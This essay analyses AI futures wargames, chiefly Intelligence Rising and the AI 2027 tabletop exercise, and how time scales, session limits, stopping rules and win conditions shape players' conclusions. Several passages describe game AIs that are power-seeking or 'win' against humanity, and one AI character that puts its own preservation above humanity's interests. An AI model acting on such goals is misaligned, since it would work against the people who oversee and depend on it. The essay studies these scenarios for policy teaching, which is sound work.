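The designers of Intelligence Rising chose a speed of AI progress they thought unlikely. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that AI in the game advances faster than in their median estimates, the dates by which they considered an advance as likely as not. They wanted players to feel how quickly AI could change the world, and they wanted to keep the geopolitics familiar. Players can imagine relations between the US and China ten years from now, but for a game that covered 40 years, the designers would have to invent new leaders, alliances and perhaps great powers.

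These are sensible reasons for a teaching game, but they mean the date of RTAI in a session isn't a forecast. Players who don't know about the choice could easily mistake the date for one, especially since AI experts run the game.

The designers report that their pace was closer to real events than they had expected. Axios similarly reported in March 2025 that AI was changing faster than they could keep up with. The pace was close partly by luck, since the designers hadn't chosen it for accuracy. Events so far bear only on the lower part of the tree, so they can't show whether the step to RTAI takes two years.

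*AI 2027* has so far erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened and found that quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. The scenario came out in April 2025, so events it places in April 2027 would happen in about May 2028.

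*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which the project published in August, reports slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. One milestone it forecasts is an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. The exercise begins close to this point, so the update is more relevant to the starting date than to the speed of play.

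The same is true of the 65% figure. It covers 2025, whereas the exercise starts in the scenario's April 2027, after AI has begun to speed up research considerably. Nobody can grade that part of *AI 2027* yet. If the lower pace also applied to the takeoff, nine months would become about 14, and a game with three-month turns would have four or five turns before superintelligence instead of three. But slow progress in 2025 doesn't show that the takeoff will be slow, because the forecast attributes the takeoff to a feedback loop that was still weak in 2025.

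### The starting point

The starting date is also a time rule, because it determines how long players have before the takeoff and which decisions have already been made. When the AI Futures exercise begins, a US company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that programs better than the best human engineers. China has stolen the coder's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and is running its own copy. Research is speeding up in both countries.

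The AI Futures Project starts the game here because it considers this the last part of its scenario that comes close to a robust prediction. It thinks that major government intervention is unlikely before this point, and that no AI company will have good enough security to keep China out. Afterwards, it expects governments to consider extreme measures, so players have more to decide.

This saves time for the period in which choices may matter most, but players can't test whether a government that acted a year earlier would have done better, or whether tighter security would have prevented the theft. Contrary Research's game instead begins in mid-2026, with the theft due in early 2027, so its players have a round or two to protect the weights.

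Intelligence Rising starts much further from its most advanced AI, with language models at the bottom of its technology tree. Its players can regulate AI, build alliances or fund safety research years before that AI is developed. The drawback is that each turn covers a long period of game time, since the game has to get through a decade in an afternoon.

Designers can also move the start as their expectations change. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an undated event listing from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a version that begins in January 2028, when a US company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee and matches the company's best engineers at coding. Each turn covers one to three months. If superintelligence is nine months away, players give between three and nine sets of orders before it arrives, depending on the turn length the facilitator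 uses.

The number of decisions players can make before the takeoff matters for play, and a later start date doesn't by itself increase it. Moving the start from April 2027 to January 2028 changes who might be in office and which chips exist, but if the AI is equally advanced at both starts, the takeoff is just as close.

### Two attempts at a pause

Thomas Kwa played the AI Futures exercise twice and describes two games in which this distance may have mattered. In the first, the US president was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than Kwa would expect in reality. The US led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the competent and worried country. It found both human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable, while the other players behaved as they expected their real counterparts to.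 China failed to get a pause, and the AIs won easily.

The first game resembled a policy the AI Futures Project supports. Axios' *First look* reports that the project has called for a verified slowdown between the US and China, which would delay superintelligence to 2040. In a game, such an agreement sets the speed of AI progress in place of the forecast. How well it works depends partly on the facilitator's view of pauses, so the easy win is limited evidence for the policy.

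Kwa notes that play started only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to act. With three-month turns, China would have had only three sets of orders in which to propose a deal, win over its partners and put pressure on the US. It could not have caught up in computing power in that time, since chip factories take years to build.

He also gives an explanation that has little to do with time. The US has more computing power and international influence. If talks fail, it can expect to win the race, though with some risk of an AI takeover. China would fare much worse without a deal, so it will accept almost any American offer that gives it a share of the future. When China proposes the pause, it has little to offer a US government that is ahead and isn't worried about a takeover. In the game, China couldn't persuade economic partners such as Brazil to back its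 proposal, because they were afraid to oppose the US.

The bargaining explanation fits the contrast between the games better. If both games started equally late, the late start can't explain the difference by itself, because nine months was enough for a pause when the US wanted one. But it could have made China's weak position worse. A strong country can make an acceptable offer in the first turn, while a weak one may need years to build alliances or computing power before others will consider its offers.

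Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks China could have played more aggressively. He agrees that its situation was difficult, but would like to see whether it could win by pushing harder for a deal early. If he's right, China left some useful time unused. The late start would still matter, because one cautious turn uses up a third of the available turns.

Chance may also have contributed. The player who represents the AIs draws their goals at random, and these can be aligned, misaligned or a mixture. In the China game, the AIs were strongly power-seeking, within some ethical limits. With a luckier draw, the humans might have done well even if China had failed just as badly at diplomacy. Two games with different players and possibly different AI goals aren't enough to show how much each factor contributed.

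A fairer comparison would keep the AI's goals fixed and have several groups play the China game from each of two starting points, nine months and two years before superintelligence. If China still couldn't get a deal with 15 extra months, its bargaining position would be the better explanation. If it often got one, the starting date would explain much of the original result.

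## Minutes at the table: how session limits affect decisions and negotiations

Fifteen extra simulated months would help a Chinese team only if its players also had enough real minutes to use them. In a short session, players decide with less thought and the facilitator resolves their decisions with less care. These effects can be hard to tell apart afterwards. If a treaty collapses, the players may have drafted it badly, or the facilitator may have had only 30 seconds to judge whether it would hold. The difference matters for improving the game, because a longer negotiating phase gives players more time to think but doesn't give the facilitator more time to resolve a dozen actions.

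### A treaty and a crisis on the same clock

If the facilitator's rulings and narration take ten minutes of a half-hour turn in Intelligence Rising, players have twenty minutes left. A team that talks to each of the other three teams for five minutes then has five minutes for everything else.

Players have those 20 minutes to negotiate a treaty that would take two years in reality. Two years is about 53,000 times as long, but this ratio exaggerates the loss because diplomats spend most of that time on other things. If the real delegations met on 40 days for eight hours each, they would talk for 320 hours, which is still 960 times as long as the players have. Their lawyers and technical staff would also work between the meetings.

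The game compresses a crisis much less. If real officials had six hours to respond to a cyberattack and players spend a half-hour turn on it, the ratio of real time to playing time is only 12 to 1. In these examples, the treaty is compressed 80 times as much as the crisis. Players might conclude that governments are better at emergencies than at agreements, when the game simply gave them a more realistic amount of time for emergencies.

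Some exercises remove the mismatch by playing only the crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes one that the think tank held in Washington in April 2025. Participants represented US bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign actors such as China. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company, then signs of foreign interference, and had to respond in real time. Time pressure is part of what the organisers of this exercise want to imitate, whereas in a game about a decade of diplomacy, most of it comes from the short session.

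### How the Singapore Agreement fell apart

The online game of Intelligence Rising in which China attacked Alphabet shows how much can depend on a few minutes. The facilitator and three players wrote accounts of the game.

One of the two US players wanted an international institution that would speed up safety research and restrict research into more capable AI. He began with a modest pledge to publish safety results. This grew into the Singapore Agreement, named after the voice channel where teams negotiated most of it. Under it, the US would police Alphabet, China would police Tencent, and all safety research would be public. According to the facilitator, the effort took six simulated years, which is three turns, or about an hour and a half at the usual pace.

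The US player's first draft included a line requiring China to sign a no-hacking agreement and give up a point of cyber power. After a round of bargaining with Alphabet, he asked China's player to post an amended draft quickly. China's player left the line out. The US player had to sign immediately to complete the agreement that turn, and he signed without noticing the omission.

China kept building up its cyber power. Its player later cited the omission as an example of his own sneakiness, though he said he hadn't foreseen how useful it would be. If the line had stayed in, other countries could have accused China of breaking its word when it used cyber operations against the US. The player also wrote that he had used the negotiations to distract the US from checking on China's cyber programme, which is easier when the other side has only minutes.

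The time limit affected some players more than others. China's player had played before and could act decisively from the first turn, which he admitted was a little unfair. Alphabet's player wanted to do some of his research in secret but didn't really understand how secret actions worked. In a game that lasts one afternoon, a beginner may still be learning the rules when the important decisions come up.

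The agreement broke down after the US let Alphabet research autonomous cyber weapons to counter China's lead. Alphabet went further and openly researched human-level decision-making, a step towards AGI. By the time the US player realised this, his team had used both of its actions for the turn. He later thought he could still have tried announcing that the US military was invading Alphabet, leaving the facilitator to decide whether the rules allowed it, but he hadn't thought of this in the roughly two minutes he had. China attacked Alphabet, and the agreement, which had taken three turns to build, collapsed within about ten minutes.

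The US player took this as a lesson about the real world. "It may come down to 2 hair-pulling minutes", he wrote, adding that he had never had a visceral sense of such mistakes before. Some historical cases fit this reading. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose decision likely helped prevent a nuclear war. In 1983, Petrov had only minutes to judge whether a missile warning was real.

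One could instead blame the schedule for the error. At 24 simulated days a minute, the two minutes correspond to about seven weeks, and the ten-minute collapse to about eight months. A US government that discovered a company breaking a treaty would not have to improvise a response alone in two minutes, and a president would not normally sign a treaty before anyone had compared the new draft with the old one.

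The second reading fits this game better. Petrov's decision was urgent because a real missile would have arrived within the hour, while Alphabet's research took a two-year turn. But time pressure doesn't explain everything. The US team chose to tolerate a breach of its own agreement, and the player regretted not demanding much more in return. The two-action limit had also left the team without a regular move, so more minutes would have helped only if the player had thought of the irregular one and the facilitator had accepted it.

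Facilitators could test this by stopping the clock for ten minutes whenever a team learns that another has broken a treaty. If teams still failed to respond, lack of time would be a poor explanation.

### Negotiations in the last turns

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that races in Intelligence Rising often lead to endgame talks between the US and China. These talks take place under time pressure and usually fail to produce an arrangement that satisfies both. Even when the teams sign a hasty agreement, one of them often defects. The facilitators saw the best chances of a good outcome when players recognised the scale of the problem early, built trust over several simulated years and eventually agreed on a treaty with rigorous verification.

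The talks may have failed for reasons other than a lack of time. Teams that can agree easily may do so early in the game, which leaves the harder cases for the end. By then, one side may also be so close to RTAI that it sees little reason to compromise.

The subject is also difficult. The facilitators came to believe that a good outcome often requires the US and China to guarantee each other's autonomy, so that neither fears the other's RTAI enough to attack. But the country that gets RTAI first could break its promise. To prevent this, the two rivals would have to build technical safeguards into their most sensitive AI systems and let each other check them. Players can't design such a scheme in ten minutes and might not manage it in an hour. The 43 games therefore don't show how much of the players' difficulty came from the problem itself and how much came from the short deadline.

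### Experiments with bargaining deadlines

Laboratory experiments can make this separation, because the experimenters can change the deadline and leave the problem as it is. Their results partly conflict.

Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988) found that agreements cluster just before the deadline. This pattern changed less than other features of the outcome when the bargaining problem changed. Court cases also tend to settle close to trial. In one sample described by Williams (1983), 70% of cases settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13% on the day of trial.

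*Optimism, Deadline Effect and Stochastic Deadlines* offers a theoretical explanation for last-minute agreements. If both sides are too optimistic about their bargaining power, each waits until the deadline for the other to give in. So if teams in an AI futures game sign their treaties in the last minute of a turn, the turn wasn't necessarily too short, because they might also have waited until the last minute of a turn twice as long.

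There is evidence that deadlines help negotiations. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne, 1998) pooled the results of experiments with different forms of time pressure. Negotiators under high pressure made more concessions, cooperated more and were more likely to reach an agreement than those under low pressure. If this carried over directly to games, half-hour turns would make treaties easier to conclude.

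An experiment with 360 students at Bilkent University in 2014 and 2015 found the opposite. The students played, in pairs, the heads of two departments dividing a salary budget. A general knowledge quiz first established which of them was the better performer, and the experimenters told both that the better performer had received two thirds of the budget in the past. This gave the quiz winner an argument for a two-thirds share, while the loser could argue for an equal split. The two then exchanged offers and messages by computer, and both got nothing if they ran out of time. Some pairs had ten minutes and others 90 seconds.

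| | 10 minutes | 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 89 | 70 |
| Pairs that failed to agree | 4.5% | 31.4% |
| Average number of proposals per pair | 11.5 | 5.2 |
| Share of agreements made in the last tenth of the time | 41% | 73% |
| Quiz winner's average share in agreements | 59% | 60% |

With 45 seconds, the failure rate rose to 38%. Pairs with 90 seconds still exchanged about five proposals, so the short deadline left time to make offers. Opening offers were about equally far apart in both groups, and the terms of the agreements hardly differed. The main difference was that far more pairs with the shorter deadline ran out of time before settling.

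A simple model shows how time pressure can increase concessions and still prevent agreement. Suppose the opening demands are G points apart, the two sides together concede r points a minute, and they have t minutes. They agree if r × t is at least G. With a gap of 20 points and concessions of 2 points a minute, they need ten minutes. If a five-minute deadline makes them concede 50% faster, they close only 15 points of the gap and fail to agree. If it makes them concede three times as fast, they agree with more than a minute to spare.

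In the Bilkent experiment, the shorter deadline cut the time by 85%, so pairs that would have used the full ten minutes had to concede almost seven times as fast. Sixty-nine percent of pairs still reached an agreement, which suggests that many sped up a lot. Whether a deadline helps therefore depends on how short it is and how far apart the parties begin. The short deadline seemed to hurt pairs most when their first offers were furthest apart, though the evidence was not conclusive.

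Several features of an AI treaty make a short deadline more harmful. The treaty is complicated, and Stuhlmacher and colleagues found that time pressure affected negotiators' strategies less when the negotiation was complex or the opponent was inflexible. A Chinese team that considers American dominance unacceptable could easily be inflexible, as could an American team that expects to win the race.

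Players also negotiate on behalf of others. *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation* describes an experiment based on the game of chicken, in which each side gains by standing firm if the other gives way, but both do badly if neither gives way. The effect of time pressure depended on whether people were accountable to constituents. It made people less competitive when they negotiated only for themselves. It's unclear which group the players of an AI futures game resemble, because they speak for a whole country but answer only to one or two teammates.

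Finally, a treaty can cover several issues that matter more to one side than to the other. The US might care most about inspections, and China most about a guarantee of its autonomy. Each could then give the other what it wants most while conceding little. Negotiation researchers call such a deal integrative, and the parties can find it only by learning what the other side values. De Dreu (2003), in *Time pressure and closing of the mind in negotiation*, expected time pressure to make people think less systematically, rely more on rules of thumb and reach fewer integrative agreements. He concluded that limited time "may be one of the key enemies of integrative negotiation".

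Speed can also make concessions worse for the side that makes them. Abramson writes in *Time-Pressured Negotiations* that 80% of concessions can come in the last 20% of the negotiating time, and he considers how a party can avoid ones it will regret. The US player unknowingly made such a concession by signing the Singapore Agreement without its no-hacking clause.

More time isn't always better. Alberti and colleagues (2017) found that longer horizons led to more disagreements because bargainers conceded less. Practice may also substitute for time. Sutter, Kocher and Strauss (2003) studied the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can only accept or reject. Under time pressure, people rejected about 60% of offers, compared with 20% without it, but the difference disappeared when they played repeatedly with new partners. Because most groups play an AI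 futures game only once, a facilitator could give them practice with a ten-minute negotiation on an unimportant topic before the first turn.

Another option is to hide the exact deadline. In the theoretical model above, the rush at the end disappears if the deadline is random and the parties can make offers very frequently. A facilitator could let teams talk for 15 minutes and then roll a die every minute, ending the talks on a six. The talks would last six more minutes on average, and a team that waited for the last moment would risk getting no deal. But teams that have to walk between rooms can't make an offer every few seconds, so the theory may not apply. An unlucky roll could also cut off a nearly finished treaty.

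### The facilitator's workload

When four teams each choose two policy actions and one research plan, the facilitator of Intelligence Rising has 12 things to resolve every turn. If resolving them takes ten minutes, each one gets 50 seconds, including any dice rolls. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found it harder to keep track of the state of the world in online games, where players were talking in several video calls at once and sending private messages.

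The facilitator as well as the players lacked time during the game's most dramatic ten minutes, and his hurried ruling may have contributed to the end of the Singapore Agreement. He later wrote that Alphabet could plausibly have hidden its research from the US, because it had the stronger cyber capabilities. He thought he should have rolled dice to settle this, but the move had caught him off guard. If Alphabet had kept its work secret, China might not have attacked that turn.

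Short turns can make the problem worse. If designers replace one two-year turn with eight three-month turns and keep two actions per team, the number of policy actions in those two years rises from eight to 64. At 50 seconds each, the rulings alone would take 53 minutes.

A longer session doesn't necessarily help either. One participant in the AI Futures Project's exercise, which took six hours or more, felt they had learned about as much from a game in a fairly similar format that lasted an hour and a half. In both games, the player wanted accurate responses to people's creative strategies but felt that the facilitator had time only for quick, improvised rulings.

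This is one person's impression, and people can learn a lot from a game that isn't realistic. But round length could plausibly explain why four times as much session time made no difference to the rulings. If both games use half-hour rounds, the short one has three rounds and the long one has 12, but the facilitator has the same short time for rulings in every round. To improve the rulings, the organisers would have to use the extra hours for longer rounds.

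Quick rulings probably disadvantage unusual proposals the most. A facilitator can judge an export ban in 50 seconds because there are many precedents. A proposal for a jointly owned AI laboratory under international guard takes longer to think through, and a facilitator without that time may give it poor odds or assume the usual outcome. If so, players would learn that only familiar moves work, and might conclude that there are few alternatives to racing.

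Wargamers often deal with the workload by adding people. A "white cell" is one or more participants whose explicit job is to adjudicate, so one person could judge cyber operations while another handles domestic politics. Ten of the 43 games listed in the study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues had more than one facilitator, but the study doesn't compare their rulings with those in the other games. Two adjudicators need time to agree with each other, or their rulings may be inconsistent.

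### Longer formats and what they cost

Gruetzemacher and colleagues distinguish three types of wargame by length. A decision game takes one or two hours. Participants read a prompt and answer questions about what they would do and why. Their answers often don't affect how the scenario continues, so nobody has to adjudicate them. A tabletop exercise such as Intelligence Rising takes longer, and the facilitator resolves the actions. A full-scale wargame lasts several days, sometimes more than a week, and can represent complicated interactions in much more detail.

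Longer games need much more staff and player time. Full-scale wargames take months to plan, sometimes a year or more, and often need many adjudicators, facilitators and note-takers. A session of Intelligence Rising with 12 players and four and a half hours of play uses 54 player-hours. A three-day game with 30 participants playing eight hours a day would use 720, more than 13 times as many. Ministers and chief executives would also be hard to recruit for three days, so organisers might gain time for negotiation but lose the people whose decisions they most want to study.

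The facilitators suggest a compromise, a matrix game longer than the usual tabletop exercise but shorter than a full-scale wargame. They also recommend narrower games about specific risks. Players in a game about a single treaty, for example, could spend a whole afternoon on its verification rules, though they would no longer see how the treaty interacts with elections, spying and new products.

Playing by message also gives everyone more time. After an opening session, each team could send one set of written orders a week, and the facilitator would have a day or two to resolve them instead of ten minutes. Five turns would take five weeks. At two hours a week, each player would spend ten hours in total, about twice as long as a normal session, but nobody would have to take several days off work. Teams could consult experts, compare drafts of a treaty and sleep on a decision.

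Games played by message lose momentum. People answer late or drop out, and one absent president can hold up everyone else. Teams with more free time gain an advantage that has nothing to do with the countries they represent. Crises also become unrealistically slow, because a two-hour emergency that players discuss for a week lasts 84 times as long as it would in reality. A mixed format could avoid this by having players negotiate treaties by message between sessions and handle emergencies live.

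Organisers who have only one afternoon can save drafting time by preparing a template treaty with standard clauses on inspections, penalties and shared research, and letting teams fill in the terms. Before anyone signs, the facilitator could read out every change since the last draft, which would take a minute and would have caught the missing no-hacking clause. With a template, however, players may negotiate only the clauses the designers thought of.

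## The rules that end a game and the futures they leave out

A game can test a treaty only until play stops. A treaty that would have broken down in its tenth year looks like a success if the game ends in the treaty's second year. The rule that ends play therefore affects both what players conclude and any statistics that facilitators compile across many games.

### How games end

The early free-form version of Intelligence Rising usually ran until RTAI emerged. CSER defines RTAI partly by its practically irreversible effects, so its arrival is a natural place to stop. The designers later added victory conditions, along with other changes meant to keep the exercise focused on its aims and easier to evaluate.

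*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures* gives players two ways to win. A team wins if one of its powers (hard, soft, cyber or budget) stays 3 points above the next highest team's for a full turn. It also wins if it safely develops a transformative technology. This can be AGI or comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a large collection of specialised AI systems that together can do what an AGI could. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero, or if a team develops a transformative technology without sufficient safety measures.

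Because the lead has to last a full turn, rivals get another set of orders to reduce it. If China reaches 7 in cyber power while the next team has 4, the other teams have one turn to raise their own scores or lower China's. With two-year turns, a winner has dominated for two years. Under the same rule with three-month turns, a country could win by leading for only three months.

Neither the win nor the loss conditions cover a group that finishes all its turns with stability intact and no RTAI. Nobody has won, although many people would consider 12 years without a catastrophe a good result.

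Other games stop on schedule. Contrary Research's game ends after six rounds, and the team with the highest composite of its four private scores wins. De Nooijer and Stolk developed the wargame described in *REAIM War Game* for the Dutch government, which wanted it for a summit on responsible military AI. It has three turns, each covering 6 to 12 months, followed by a debrief. RAND's Robot Insurgency has no winner. Smith and colleagues asked participants to recommend a US government response, and the exercise ends without showing whether that response would work.

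A fixed last turn can end a game before its plot is resolved. In *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a game designer describes attending a Berkeley playtest of The Endgame, a three-round role-play by D. Scott Phoenix for about 40 people. Three players representing the public spent two rounds grumbling, then launched some sort of coup against the US government. The group never resolved it. The designer blames the game's structure, and the number of rounds probably contributed, since a team that needs two of three rounds to get organised has little time left to see the result.

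### Two written endings and an open exercise

The exercise based on the *AI 2027* scenario need not steer players towards either of the scenario's two endings. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending even when writing the scenario. They wrote it one period at a time until it ended, then scrapped it and did the same again. This produced the "race" ending, which goes terribly for humanity. They later added the "slowdown" ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

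The exercise leaves the ending open. Adler, in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, writes that a facilitator guides players through possible outcomes beyond the two in the scenario. The two attempts at a pause are consistent with this, since one succeeded and the other ended in a victory for the AIs.

The premises still narrow the range of endings. The forecast makes superintelligence the default, and a facilitator from the team that wrote both endings judges what could prevent it. The facilitator may find events that resemble those endings more plausible, without meaning to steer anyone. Organisers could check this by asking someone who disagrees with the forecast to run the same exercise.

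The length of the exercise also limits which futures a group can play to the end. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at every task in one year, but Kokotajlo's team thinks this could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, which would mean about ten weeks or five years. With three-month turns, the fast version fits into a single turn, while the slow version takes 20 turns, or ten hours at half an hour each. A six-hour exercise has room for 12 turns at most, so a group playing the slow version would have to stop well before the end.

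### How the stopping rule changes the results

Suppose RTAI would arrive within 12 years in half of all plausible worlds. RTAI appears in every finished game if groups play until it arrives, but in half of the games if they stop after six two-year turns. The worlds are the same under both rules, but someone who has watched ten finished games under the first has seen RTAI arrive every time and could easily come to think it inevitable.

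A facilitator who promises to play until RTAI arrives still has limited session time. If RTAI is still decades away after four hours, the facilitator can stop the game or speed up AI progress until RTAI arrives. Stopping leaves a slow world out of the finished games, while speeding up progress turns it into a fast one.

Even small differences in the number of turns can matter. Take the team from the technology tree example, which has three researchers and a 70% chance of completing a level each turn. It needs four levels to reach RTAI. The table shows what would happen over many games that differ only in when they stop:

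| Two-year turns played | Share of games that reach RTAI | Average arrival in those games |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | year 8.0 |
| 5 | 54% | year 9.1 |
| 6 | 75% | year 9.9 |
| 7 | 88% | year 10.5 |
| No limit | 100% | year 11.4 |

Intelligence Rising has four to six turns. In this example, with the same team and the same dice, playing six turns instead of four takes an extra hour and triples the share of games that reach RTAI. In a real session, several teams advance through the technology tree, so RTAI would tend to arrive earlier, but the number of turns would still affect how often players see it.

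The average dates in the table are too early because of what statisticians call censoring. The observer stops watching before an event has happened and knows only that it would have come later, if at all. Say five groups play for up to 12 years. RTAI arrives in years 6, 8 and 10 in three of the games, and the other two stop at year 12 without it. The three games with RTAI have an average arrival of 8 years. But in the other two it would arrive after year 12, so the true average is at least

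(6 + 8 + 10 + 12 + 12) / 5 = 9.6 years.

If the missing arrivals came in years 20 and 30, the average would be 14.8 years. If RTAI never arrived in one of those worlds, there would be no meaningful average.

The median is more robust here, because the middle arrival of the five is in year 10 whatever happens after year 12. Facilitators could also report the share of games with RTAI by a given year, which is 20% by year 6, 40% by year 8 and 60% by year 10. They would only need to record when each game stopped and when RTAI arrived, if it did. Without the number of turns, readers can't do this calculation for the 43 Intelligence Rising games.

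These corrections assume that games stop for reasons unrelated to AI progress, such as the end of a room booking. A game that ends in year 6 because global stability has reached zero may break that assumption. For example, a war may have destroyed the chip factories, so that RTAI would have come decades later or not at all. Games reach RTAI only if stability doesn't reach zero first, so players see RTAI arrive in a more stable set of worlds than the game produces overall.

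Avin and colleagues say they stress in every debrief that the game's fast timeline is a bias. Facilitators could take a minute or two to add a similar warning about the stopping rule.

### Pauses, stagnation and slow decline

Some futures rarely appear in games because they take too long to unfold. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that games often went better when teams paused before AGI or CAIS, but a short game is a weak test of a pause. Suppose a pause has a 5% chance of collapsing each year. If the game stops a year after teams sign the agreement, players see the pause hold 95% of the time. But it has only a 51% chance of lasting 13 years, roughly the time from 2027 to the date the AI Futures Project proposes for superintelligence under a slowdown.

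Stagnation is even harder to play. If investors lose interest or research runs into an obstacle, the most important fact about the next decade of AI may be that little happens. That isn't exciting to play, so a facilitator will be tempted to introduce a breakthrough. Avin and colleagues acknowledged that dramatic, rapid change wouldn't appeal to everyone and wrote that they were exploring versions with less of it.

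A game can end before a slow decline triggers any loss condition. If global stability starts at 7 and falls by half a point per turn, it takes 14 turns, or 28 years, to reach zero. A six-turn game would end with stability at 4.

Players also don't see societies recover from collapse, because the game ends when stability reaches zero, whereas real countries can rebuild after wars and revolutions. The REAIM wargame allows some recovery by moving a society's stability halfway back towards equilibrium after any turn whose events don't affect it. A society 4 points below equilibrium would be 2 points below after one such turn and 1 point below after another.

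That wargame can also cover long periods because it jumps forward several years after each turn to bring in new AI capabilities. With four-year jumps, three turns and the two jumps between them would span about ten years, but players would make decisions in at most three of those years.

Intelligence Rising could treat a pause similarly. Once the teams had signed, the facilitator would move forward two years at a time and roll a ten-sided die for each step. The pause would collapse on a one, and this 10% chance every two years is close to the 5% annual risk in the example. Seven rolls would cover 14 years in about a minute, and any team that wanted to break the pause could interrupt.

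### The safety roll

When a team builds RTAI, a dice roll usually determines whether the outcome is good. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that this is true even when the teams have a treaty. Safety research can improve the odds. In the game with the Singapore Agreement, Alphabet's player thought he had a reasonably good chance of developing AGI safely because the teams had made so much progress on safety.

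But players can't see most of this progress in the result of the roll. Suppose years of safety work raise the chance of a good outcome from 40% to 80%. One in five groups that do this work will still lose and may conclude that it was useless, while two in five groups that skip it will win and may conclude that it was unnecessary. Most people play only once, so they can't see how much their decisions changed the odds.

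The roll also settles the outcome at once, and either the team wins or everyone loses. Real AI systems might instead cause accidents that developers fix, or damage confined to one country, and people might disagree for years about whether a system was safe. The free-form Cambridge game that reached 2035 ended with such a disagreement. AGI existed, and sources' confidence in its safety ranged from 25% to 75%. The players stopped without an answer, which is unsatisfying but may be closer to what a government would face.

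When several teams reach RTAI on the final turn, each rolls separately. If one unsafe system is enough for everyone to lose, the risk of losing grows with the number of teams. When each system has an 80% chance of being safe, everyone survives 64% of the time with two teams, 51% with three and 41% with four.

Long turns may artificially increase this danger, because teams that are really a year apart finish in the same turn and all of them roll. With shorter turns, the leader could perhaps use its safe RTAI to help the others with safety, or to stop them.

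In the AI Futures Project's exercise, a dice roll before play sets the AI's values. Adler rolled for his AI character and got a system that wasn't evil but would choose its own preservation over doing what was right for humanity. The other players then had several rounds to discover this and respond. Luck still matters, but its consequences unfold during play, and the AI's values can fall between safe and catastrophic.

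The facilitator could also replace the single roll with several smaller ones, such as rolling a ten-sided die in each of the three turns after deployment, with a one meaning disaster. The total risk would be 27%, about the same as a single roll with a 30% chance of failure. A two could mean a serious accident that teams can respond to, perhaps by shutting the system down. This only works if the group keeps playing after RTAI.

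### Life after RTAI

Most groups get a short narration instead. In one game, after the Singapore Agreement collapsed and China attacked Alphabet, the US retaliated with nuclear weapons. China's coalition nevertheless gained a decisive advantage in cyber power. China then built CAIS and spent years checking its safety before fully deploying it. The facilitator rolled a ten-sided die to determine whether the system was safe. It was, and China used it to establish communist rule over the world.

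The facilitator summarized these events in a few sentences and added that the group didn't explore the near-collapse of the United States in much detail. China had won under the rules. Whether its rule brought prosperity or permanent tyranny, and whether anyone could still resist it, would have mattered at least as much as who won.

China's years of safety checks also seem to conflict with the finding that no team has ever chosen to delay deployment. Perhaps Gruetzemacher and colleagues didn't count this case because China no longer had a serious rival. If so, their finding is about teams in a race, and we can infer little from it about what a team would do once it felt secure.

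A practical reason to stop early is that the facilitator would have little evidence for rulings about a world with RTAI. Even if RTAI arrived in 2035, that world would probably be at least as unfamiliar as the distant politics that the designers chose to avoid.

### One winner or universal loss

The win condition contributed to the collapse of the Singapore Agreement. China was about to win through its lead in cyber power, and the US player considered breaking the agreement because he saw that research by Alphabet could stop China from winning and prolong the game. He later wrote that he should have realised sooner that another team's victory was better than a loss for everyone.

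He said that in this game either one party wins or all parties lose, with no way for everybody to win. He could have decided that he cared more about the world surviving than about who won, but he felt he shouldn't play that way in a fun, competitive game. Near the end, he backed Alphabet's attempt to build AGI, which felt wrong to him but seemed better than letting China win. He had tried to cooperate earlier because he liked the idea, though the rules gave him no incentive to do so.

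How much a team values a rival's victory affects whether it should race. Suppose a team values its own victory at 1, a rival's victory at w and a universal loss at 0. If the team races, it wins with probability p, and otherwise everyone loses. If it holds back, the rival wins safely. Racing is the better choice when p is greater than w. A team that cares only about winning has a w of 0 and should race even with a 5% chance of success. A team that considers a rival's victory 80% as good as its own should race only if its chance is above 80%.

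Some real leaders might set w very low. In the failed attempt at a pause, for instance, the Chinese team found American dominance unacceptable. But that is a judgement about a particular government, which players can make as part of their role. Rules that count every rival's victory as a defeat push all teams towards the same judgement.

Intelligence Rising's rules don't explicitly limit victory to one team, and two teams could presumably develop safe RTAI in the same turn. But a lasting treaty doesn't count as a victory for anyone, and the US player asked for a version with a global cooperative win.

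### Clear endings and their alternatives

Clear endings do have advantages. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* considers a game without win conditions, in which the organisers run the simulation and see what happens. The designer finds this more "scientific" but wants some kind of win state to make the game satisfying to play. A conventional target, such as controlling a certain share of the world's data centres, would defeat the purpose of a game about an existential threat. Instead, each faction could have its own win conditions, and everyone else would lose if the AI met its own. Several factions could win together if their conditions were compatible.

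A shared stopping point also protects time for the debrief. Avin and colleagues hold theirs immediately after the role-play. They reveal whatever was still hidden, and players assess how well their roles met their goals. They consider the players' comments crucial for challenging the facilitator's biases, so a group that keeps playing during this time loses an important check on the game. Contrary Research's game also reveals each team's secret objective at the end, which can explain decisions that had seemed irrational.

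Designers can keep these advantages without a single winner. Contrary Research already gives its teams different aims, some of them compatible. The European team tries to prevent any one actor from dominating, while the safety-focused company tries to show that safe AI can succeed commercially. Both teams could achieve their aims, but only one team can have the highest composite score. If every team scoring above 60 out of 100 succeeded, helping another team would not in itself hurt a team's own chances. Intelligence Rising could let all teams win if a verified treaty lasted three turns and stability stayed above 5. But players might sign a treaty just because the rules reward it, so this version would be a poor test of whether rivals cooperate on their own.

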